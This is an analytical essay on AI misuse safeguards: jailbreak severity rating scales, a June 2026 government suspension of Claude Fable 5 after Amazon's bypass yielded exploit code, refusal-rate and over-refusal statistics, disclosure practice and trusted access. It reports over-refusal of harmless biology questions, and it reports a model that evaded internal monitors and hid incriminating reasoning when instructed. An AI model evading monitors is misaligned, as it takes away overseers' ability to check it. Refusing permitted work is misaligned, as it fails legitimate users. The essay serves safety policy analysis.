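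High scores on tests don't necessarily mean that a model can help someone do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together represent how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

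The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants did not have to bypass any. The internet group was the baseline *B*, and the difference between the groups measured the gain almost directly.

Four people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them increasingly believed that AI would have helped.

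This result challenges the premise that dangerous capability rises with general capability, at least if "dangerous" means useful to someone working in a lab. The same models did well on biology benchmarks. But the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect, because only nine people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

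Hong and colleagues also looked for partial progress. More people in the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range, 0.74 to 2.62, again included no effect. These models most likely helped novices a little, mainly in getting started.

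It is unclear how far the result applies to newer models. Participants struggled most to get useful help with molecular cloning, which required the models to analyse sequences. On the cloning questions that Zhu and colleagues used, accuracy rose from 63.6% for Sonnet 4, a model from about the time of the trial, to 97.0% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. But these are benchmark scores, and the trial's main lesson is that benchmarks can mislead. A comparable trial with 2026 models would be much better evidence than another set of questions, but nobody seems to have published one.

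The trial also provides little evidence about people with training. A scientist in a state weapons programme already has the manual skills that novices lack, so she might need only a correct answer. In cybersecurity there may be no manual step, and in AISI's tests the models carried out the attack themselves.

### Models that refuse more often

A more capable model might be better at recognising misuse, which could weaken the premise that safeguards do not improve fast enough. The formula gives the gain *G* from a successful bypass. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, its expected gain is *q* × *G*. Safeguards keep up if *q* falls enough that this expected gain does not rise as models improve.

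OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of almost five. Applied to the invented scores, that improvement leads to opposite results depending on the baseline:

| | Gain from a successful bypass | Share that get through | Expected gain |
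|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 41% | 2.1 |
| Newer model, baseline still 35 | 48 | 8.5% | 4.1 |
| Newer model, baseline now 70 | 13 | 8.5% | 1.1 |

If the baseline stays fixed, the expected gain doubles despite the better safeguards. If open-weight models also catch up, the expected gain falls by about half. So the premise about safeguards can be false, at least when a developer works hard on them and attackers make only one attempt.

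Greater capability may not be the reason Astra refuses more. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new safety training methods, and AISI's Davies found that capability explained little of the difference between models. A developer that builds a stronger model without investing in its safeguards shouldn't expect it to refuse more.

The average refusal rate is also less relevant to a skilled attacker who has found a universal jailbreak. His *q* is close to 1, so he gets almost all of the rise in *G*. Better safeguards mainly protect against people who can't find such a jailbreak or get one from someone else. That group may well be the largest, but it probably doesn't include the attackers who could do the most with a stronger model.

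Developers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and greater capability can also weaken this safeguard. OpenAI found that Astra could control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. The tests were about a model acting against its developer, but a user who has jailbroken a model might give it the same instruction.

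### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use stronger models too, and they don't need a bypass. A company that uses a model to find and fix flaws in its systems leaves less for an attacker to exploit, even one with an equally good model. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who criticizes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its tactics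 in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Both may be right about different organisations. A large technology company can run a model over all its code and issue patches quickly. A hospital depends on software that others wrote and may be unable to switch off a vital machine to update it. A stronger model will help the hospital's attackers before it helps the hospital, because finding a flaw takes less time than installing the fix everywhere.

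AISI describes the lag of four to seven months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A bypass cuts this time short by giving an attacker the capability while defenders are still looking for the flaws it can exploit. Even if open-weight models would have given him the same capability a few months later, he can use those months to break into systems that their owners would have repaired by then.

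Defenders benefit more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. A model might help design a vaccine as easily as it helps someone make a pathogen, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to everyone at risk. Defensive gains are therefore a better objection to the argument in cybersecurity than in biology, where the laboratory trial is a stronger one.

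## How serious a given bypass is: the Fable 5 suspension and the rating scales

How much a bypass helps attackers depends on what they could already do, but people who agree on that can still disagree completely about a particular case. In June 2026 the US government treated one bypass of Claude Fable 5 as a reason to bar all foreign nationals from using the model, while Anthropic considered the same bypass trivial. There was no agreed measure of severity that either side could appeal to, though the industry has since drafted two.

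### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Because the company could not check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon engineers had given the US Commerce Department a report that day, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026).

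Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify a number of software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On the evening of the order, Anthropic mentioned only the flaws, which it called minor and previously known, and it did not disclose the exploit code until a fuller account on 30 June. The omission may have been innocent, since the company was reacting within hours to a letter that gave no details. But the exploit code looks like the worst part of the finding, because Anthropic's own list of tasks puts exploit development in the high-risk class that Fable 5 should block.

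Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models could identify the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that Amazon's technique had reached only into Fable 5's safety margin.

Anthropic trained the new classifier anyway, working closely with the government, and accepted more false positives to block the technique in over 99% of cases. By Anthropic's account, Haiku 4.5 can also do what the classifier stops Fable 5 from doing, so accepting more false positives was an odd choice. It makes more sense if the technique might also have worked on harder targets, or if Anthropic needed a fix to get the order lifted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Some US organisations had already regained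 access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June.

Much of this account rests on Anthropic's word alone. News outlets reported the order and Amazon's part in it, but the description of the technique, the tests on other models and the 99% figure all come from Anthropic, which has the most at stake. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Its posts don't explain how it ran the comparison with other models. It matters whether the weaker models were pointed towards the faulty file, because that would make the task easier than searching a whole codebase.

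The government's reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities without specifying the concern, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an urgent report from Amazon set off a scramble inside the White House. That supports Anthropic's view of what caused the order. But Axios also places the episode in a long-running battle between the Trump administration and Anthropic, so the technical finding may not have been the only motive. Axios points out that Amazon's motive is puzzling too, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

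### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic's case against the order was roughly this:

1. The bypass revealed only what other public models would also reveal.
2. A bypass that reveals nothing more gives attackers no new ability.
3. Recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people use is justified only if attackers gain some new ability.
4. Therefore the recall was not justified.

The weak point is the first premise, which is about the answers in Amazon's report, while the decision to suspend the model was about the technique that produced them. A technique may do more than its first demonstration shows. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. If Amazon's technique gave access to that ability, the easy flaws in the report would be a poor measure of the danger.

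Finding out how far the technique reaches requires using it on code whose flaws only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, and it had over two weeks to check. But the tests it describes are of other models on the same flaws, not of Fable 5 on harder ones. On 12 June the government presumably knew even less, and an official who didn't know how far the technique reached could reasonably have wanted to stop its use while someone found out.

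Anthropic's best reply is that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so if one is enough for a recall, that standard, applied consistently, would stop every developer from releasing new models. This is a good objection to a permanent ban. It is weaker against a short suspension, though even a short one is disruptive if it can happen after every such report.

The two sides also had no shared definition of "severe". If severity depends on the type of task, the exploit code is serious, because Fable 5 should refuse exploit development. But the code is not severe when measured by what an attacker gains over the baseline, since Haiku 4.5 can also write it. Kumari reports that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as whether it led to unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Nobody has reported any harm from Amazon's technique, so by that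 standard it was not severe either. However, this standard doesn't help a government trying to prevent harm, because it can be applied only after the consequences are known.

The same problem came up again within weeks. On 10 July, Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as those that had led to the controls on Fable. If Anthropic described Amazon's technique correctly, they were more severe, because they were universal and Amazon's was narrow. In that case, a government acting on severity alone would have had a better reason to suspend GPT-5.6 than Fable 5.

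### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) in July, after restoring access to Fable 5. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get the level.

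Capability gain is how far a single successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because an attacker who has to tell which exploits work is supplying the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. GTG-1002's operators had to do this when Claude gave them passwords that failed.

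Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Help for expert hackers counts under capability gain. A jailbreak that gave a hacker excellent exploits, but only after hours of delicate prompting, could therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

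Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, can score zero.

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests why adding the scores might make sense. Suppose that the danger of a jailbreak is the product of four factors, one for each axis: *g* for gain, *b* for breadth, *e* for ease and *d* for discoverability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

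log(*g* × *b* × *e* × *d*) = log *g* + log *b* + log *e* + log *d*

If each score stands for one of these logarithms, adding one point to any score multiplies the danger by a fixed factor. The exception is when the capability gain, *g*, is zero. The product is then zero, however broad, easy and well known the jailbreak is, but the other three scores could still add up to a high total. Anthropic handles this case with a separate rule that stops the scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 if capability gain scores zero.

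The other axes have no such rule. A zero for discoverability means only that the technique is hard to obtain, and somebody may still obtain it.

Anthropic may set the final level above the total but not below it. It may raise the level, for example, if developers can't fix the jailbreak soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other unfixed findings. It would also raise the level if the output was dangerous enough on its own, such as a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

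### The Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework until then. It has almost the same four components under slightly different names. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The rater scores each component from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

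| Component | Scores 0 if | Scores 3 if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of deployment | A very knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort to automate a cyber task |
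| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain again counts most because it limits how much the other scores can change the result. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak adds no capability unless the model can do it better than they can.

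The outlet found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The overlap is unsurprising either way, because Anthropic drafted its scale with a group that included fellow Forum members Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

In the Forum's framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the two ends of the capability gain component measure different things, which may cause trouble. A zero compares the jailbroken model with the attacker's other tools, while a three compares it with the same model without safeguards, which measures the jailbreak tax. Suppose a jailbreak leaves a model's ability intact, but the model is only slightly better than free alternatives. That jailbreak fits the description of a three, even though the attacker gains barely more than he would from one that scores zero. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by defining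 the top score in terms of what experts gain.

### Log4Shell before and after

Both frameworks measure gain against the tools that exist at the time of the rating. Scoring Anthropic's Log4Shell example on the company's own draft scale shows how this affects a rating. Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In December 2021, before anyone had published the flaw, the gain would be very high, because an attacker who alone knew about it could have broken into servers around the world. But if the jailbreak found this flaw and no other, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. The power to raise the level matters here, because the case Anthropic gives for using it is a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software.

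Today, when every scanner detects the flaw, the same jailbreak would score zero for gain and the rater would stop there.

Anthropic leaves out a case between these dates. Attackers began to exploit Log4Shell on a large scale within days of its publication, while most servers were still unpatched. The flaw was then at its most dangerous, but a jailbreak that revealed it would have added almost nothing, because anyone could read about it. The jailbreak's rating would therefore have fallen, since the scale rates what a jailbreak adds. CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, rates the flaw itself, and Log4Shell still has the maximum base score of 10 that it received in 2021.

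The example is also easier than a real case because it stipulates that no other tool could find the flaw. A rater in December 2021 would have had to establish that, and nobody has a list of every tool, least of all the private ones that intelligence services use. In practice, a rater tries some well-known models and scanners, which can show that a capability is widely available but not that it is unique.

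### Scoring the Amazon finding

The Forum's framework defines both ends of the scale for every component, so it is convenient to try on Amazon's technique. The illustrative scores below give a low and a high reading of the same published facts, with the decision that accounts for the difference.

| Component | Low | High | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | Whether to rate only the reported answers, or also what the technique might do on harder code |
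| Capability scope | 0 | 1 | Whether finding flaws and demonstrating an exploit are one task or two |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 3 | Whether the job is finished when the model lists the flaws, or only when someone has used them in an attack |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 3 | Whether ordinary users would come across a technique that professional researchers found |

On the low reading, the total of 3 is irrelevant because a finding with no capability gain is not a serious jailbreak. On the high reading, the total is 8 out of 12. A single point of capability gain matters most, because the other components count only if there is some gain.

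Anthropic's evidence supports the rating of zero. Its tests on weaker models are what a rater would want, and if they were fair, the reported answers gave attackers nothing new. The rating of one relies on a guess about answers that nobody has reported. But a rater who considers only the reported answers will underrate any technique whose finder chose an easy demonstration, and a responsible finder has good reason to choose one. Anthropic's draft doesn't resolve this difficulty, because it defines capability gain by what "a single successful jailbreak" does for an attacker, which can mean the reported jailbreak or the best one that an attacker could achieve.

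The discoverability scores are awkward for another reason. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique can score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if hundreds of other people might think of it independently. Anthropic described Amazon's technique as close to an everyday request from a programmer, which would mean many people could find it by accident. Anthropic also published that description on the evening of the order.

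A rating would have helped in June mainly by showing where officials and the company disagreed. They could have agreed on three of the components to within about a point and gone straight to testing whether the technique worked on harder code. They would still have had to decide what to do with the result, because a severity scale doesn't include a rule for when to withdraw a model.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems for software flaws, two of which suggest what the proposal is missing. EPSS uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Nobody has comparable data on jailbreaks, so Anthropic's scores for ease and discovery depend on a rater's opinion. SSVC is a decision tree that ends in a recommended action instead of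 a number. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by promising to start preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. That promise covers only Anthropic's own response and doesn't set a threshold for government intervention.

### A baseline that keeps rising

A moving baseline could let risk grow across the industry while no single bypass scores high. Suppose developers take turns releasing a model that scores 5 points higher on harmful tasks than the best one already available, and someone soon jailbreaks each model. Each jailbreak adds only 5 points and gets a low rating. After ten releases, attackers have gained 50 points, but no rating reflects the total.

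It would be worse if raters counted a competitor's jailbroken model as part of the baseline. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58. If everything a jailbroken Grok can do counts as widely available, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that does no better scores zero, and one company's poor safeguards make a bypass of another's look less serious. Anthropic didn't rely on this argument in June, when it said that other models could find the flaws without any bypass. But its draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, which could cover a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

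Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that it suits the scales' purpose of helping developers decide what to fix first. An engineer who spends a week blocking something that criminals can buy elsewhere has not made anyone safer, and may have neglected a jailbreak that matters. This is a good answer for a developer, which can change only its own models, but it is less convincing for a government, which can set rules for many developers at once. If five companies' models all give an attacker the same help, each company can truthfully rate its own jailbreak at zero, because the attacker could get that help from the other four. Together, though, the five models leave attackers much better off, and fixing all of them would take that help away.

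Other measures can fill part of this gap. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, has no moving baseline. Raters could also score each jailbreak twice, once against today's tools and once against the tools of a fixed date. The second score would show the total rise since that date, which the first score leaves out.

### Developers as judges of their own failures

A developer has reason to give jailbreaks of its own models low ratings, because a high rating could alarm customers or, after June, bring another government order. The Forum is not neutral either. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director describes it to a subcommittee as an industry-supported non-profit and lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's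 comparison, so the developer with the most to report may not be taking part in the scheme.

Anthropic's rule that the final level can't fall below the initial total offers some protection. But it applies only after the rater has chosen the scores, and a developer that wanted a low rating would get one by scoring capability gain at zero, which the rule doesn't prevent. The capability gain score was the only choice that mattered in the Amazon case.

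Software companies also commonly rate flaws in their own products, and this works tolerably well because outsiders can check the ratings. The CVSS formula is public, and other people can usually examine the flaw and calculate their own score. The same could work for jailbreaks if someone other than the developer had both the technique and access to the model. CAISI apparently had both when it tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing after significant jailbreaks, which would make such checks routine for one company. The evidence would be better if the testers published their own findings, rather than leaving the public to learn them from the developer.

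### Bypasses outside cybersecurity

Both scales cover only cybersecurity, although developers also build safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN has a scale that covers more fields. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes modules for chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and even copyright, each of which scores from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content a model produces. The results feed into an overall score from 0 to 10, for which 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

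score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *F* the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on models from three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

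The formula has no term for the baseline, meaning what attackers could already do. If the developers had forbidden both, a jailbreak that produced a full page of textbook chemistry could score as high as one that produced information found in no library. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell would get the same score in 2021 and today. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much a safeguard failure matters, though it is a reasonable measure of how badly the safeguards failed. Leaving out the baseline also makes the score much easier to calculate, because nobody has to find out what attackers could already do.

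Extending the two newer scales to biology would require measuring the baseline there, which is hard. The laboratory trial with novices was too small to justify scoring every biological jailbreak of mid-2025 models at zero, even if the rater considers only novices. Ease of weaponisation would also need rethinking, since most of the work after a model gives a biological answer happens in a laboratory and has little to do with skill in prompting.

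Raters also have less reason to wait for proof of severity in biology than in cybersecurity. If a cyber jailbreak reveals a flaw, a company can patch its servers, and knowledge of the flaw soon loses its value. But instructions for making a pathogen are useful for years. A biological scale might therefore give more weight to what a technique could yield than to what it has yielded so far.

### Reporting a bypass safely

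Any rating depends on somebody reporting the jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so an unreported one leaves users needlessly exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI to have the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity has had for decades. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, looks for jailbreaks itself and would benefit from such a system, but so would the developers that received the reports.

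In software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and gives it a fixed time to respond, often 90 days, before publishing. Many vendors promise in return not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Jailbreak researchers need similar protection because they have to send a model requests that its developer forbids, and the monitoring used to catch attackers may get their accounts closed too.

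Amazon's engineers instead gave their report to the Commerce Department, and Anthropic said that evening that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. If Anthropic had received the report first, with even a few days to respond, it could have run its tests on weaker models before the government acted. There is still a case for telling the government early, because a developer may play down a finding, and a jailbreak that gave attackers a truly new ability would be too urgent to keep private for three months. A shared rating scale could help, because researchers could send low-rated findings to the developer alone and critical ones to the developer and the government at the same time.

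Besides opening its HackerOne programme, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But the same technique often works on several companies' models, which is why 0DIN's formula gives credit for this, and a report to Anthropic doesn't by itself protect OpenAI's users. Forum members could pass reports to each other through their existing system for sharing threat information, but that system doesn't reach developers outside the Forum.

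Eventually publishing the details, as is customary with software flaws, is also riskier for jailbreaks. Once most users have installed a patch, publishing a software flaw does limited harm and lets others check the vendor's work. A published jailbreak may still work on other models, and small variations may get past the classifier that blocks the original. Researchers therefore have reason to keep the details secret for longer, but the public then has to rely on the developer's description, as it did in June. A developer could leave out the technique and still publish the score for each component, the models it used as the baseline and an outside tester's conclusions.

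## How developers decide what to release, and to whom

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before they know which jailbreaks people will find. Every option involves a trade-off, because very few users are malicious and every classifier makes mistakes. Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked sessions would be malicious.

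These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, since a developer can't count the malicious sessions it misses. But as long as malicious sessions are this rare, even a very accurate classifier will block mostly honest people.

### The safety margin

The developer can make the same classifier stricter or looser by changing its threshold. The middle row below repeats the example above, and all three rows are invented.

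| Setting | Malicious sessions stopped (of 100) | Harmless sessions blocked | Extra harmless blocks for each extra malicious session stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 10,000 | About 110 |
| Middle | 99 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 100 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one makes sense only if a single malicious session does more harm than 900,000 mistaken blocks. Petty fraud would not do that much harm, but a pathogen that could start a pandemic might. Fallback makes the strict setting easier to justify because each mistaken block does less harm.

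When a developer decides how many probably harmless requests to block as a safety margin, it is choosing a row of this table. A better classifier would improve every row by stopping as many malicious sessions with fewer mistaken blocks. So a developer that reports fewer blocks may have built a better classifier, let more malicious sessions through, or started to allow tasks that it used to forbid.

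*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on 26 models. Experts wrote 500 harmful prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each worded to get past safeguards, and paired every one with a harmless version. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what happened in a famous 1950 robbery, while the harmful one asks for an updated version of the crime that would defeat modern security systems. For each harmful prompt, the experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain, and a panel of language models used them to grade the answers. The score for each kind of error runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

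| Model | Risk score on harmful prompts | Over-refusal score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Among these four models, the safer ones also refused more harmless prompts, as expected from the trade-off, but the amount of over-refusal that came with greater safety varied widely. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score less than 8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, while its over-refusal score was about a quarter of Claude's. The benchmark is less informative about professionals, because its harmless prompts mostly ask for history or general education. Knight and colleagues also left out offensive cyber operations, partly because they couldn't separate out dual-use performance in that area.

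The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% less than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks were of these two kinds, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been in cybersecurity. Anthropic adds that the safeguards are as robust as before. That would mean the classifiers improved, but a count of blocks can't confirm it, because blocks also fall when a developer allows more uses. For the previous version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the reduction to a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

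### Blocking a whole field, then narrowing the block

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it chose to block almost every biology question, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic explained in August that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it developed more precise safeguards. Programmers and lawyers therefore got the model sooner, but people with harmless biology questions were mostly refused.

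Anthropic then narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, the 7 August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Healthcare professionals and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework benefited most. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

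A virologist could therefore see almost no change despite an average reduction of 85%. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists that month, it still limited those working in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus-class models. Fallback also makes research harder to reproduce, because a classifier can switch models partway through a study. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, advises scientists to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses.

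Blocking a whole field is fairly robust because the classifier only has to recognise the field of a request, not its purpose. It fails if an attacker can disguise the field, or if the danger comes from a field that nobody thought to block. Narrower blocks are less robust because the classifier must make finer distinctions, which an attacker can exploit.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic releases Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organisations, which lets it loosen the safeguards for some users without loosening them for all. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that only 11 organisations had access to Mythos in April. By June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, from about 50 organisations to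 roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. It released Fable, the public version, less than three months after it had, according to Axios, considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model, so a good enough jailbreak of Fable could give an attacker the abilities of Mythos. Opinions at launch differed on how likely that was. In Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, predicted that the safeguards would fail against even the laziest adversary. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told the same outlet that he had tried Fable 5 on real, authorised, multi-step exploitation work, and that it had handed every turn to Opus 4.8. O'Reilly's evidence is better because he tested Fable itself, while Guillemet was generalising from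 other models. But one researcher's early tests can't show that a determined attacker would also fail.

Anthropic has since added an intermediate option for enterprise customers outside its verification programme, who can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Anthropic limits what these customers can do with the model instead of vetting them individually, although a customer who had stolen source code could presumably scan that too.

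A developer can also leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Help Net Security reports that while training Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. According to Anthropic, performance in those skills stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5, and related abilities such as coding didn't suffer. A jailbreak can't unlock an ability the model doesn't have, but trusted users don't get it either. Leaving out cybersecurity abilities would therefore defeat the purpose of Mythos.

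### Who qualifies for trusted access

Trusted access means giving verified users a model with fewer restrictions in their field. Its value depends mainly on how well the verification check keeps attackers out. In the invented example, the middle setting blocked about 100,000 harmless sessions. Suppose that half of these came from professionals who could pass the check, and that two of the 99 malicious sessions came from people who could also pass it. Trusted access would then restore 25,000 harmless sessions for each malicious one it let through, compared with 10,000 for loosening the classifier. But if ten of the malicious sessions came from people who could pass the check, the figure would drop to 5,000, and trusted access would be worse than loosening the classifier.

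Both companies rely heavily on institutions for this. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* invites people to sign up to hear whether their organisation may be eligible. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers life science professionals several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs described it as invite-only in September, and by November Anthropic was taking applications from organisations doing biomedical research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company, after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

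OpenAI has been more open in cybersecurity. In April it began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less, to thousands of verified defenders. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes a tiered system that admits vetted researchers as well as organisations. A less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol followed in August. Many defenders were then facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But when OpenAI prepared to release the more dangerous GPT-6 Astra, it planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

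In April, The Next Web described a philosophical split between OpenAI, which offered broad access to verified users, and Anthropic, which controlled access tightly. The gap has since narrowed. OpenAI restricted access to its top tier as its models became more capable, while Anthropic gave more organisations access as its safeguards improved.

These rules can make access difficult for students. A biology student might be able to work under her university's or laboratory's approved access, but she probably can't qualify by herself. A security student can use the general version of a model for most coursework but may be unable to practise writing exploits with it. Independent researchers face more difficulty, because a developer can inspect a laboratory's biosafety controls but has much less evidence for assessing someone who works alone. They may be able to get access through OpenAI's cyber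 tiers, but its biology programme requires an institution.

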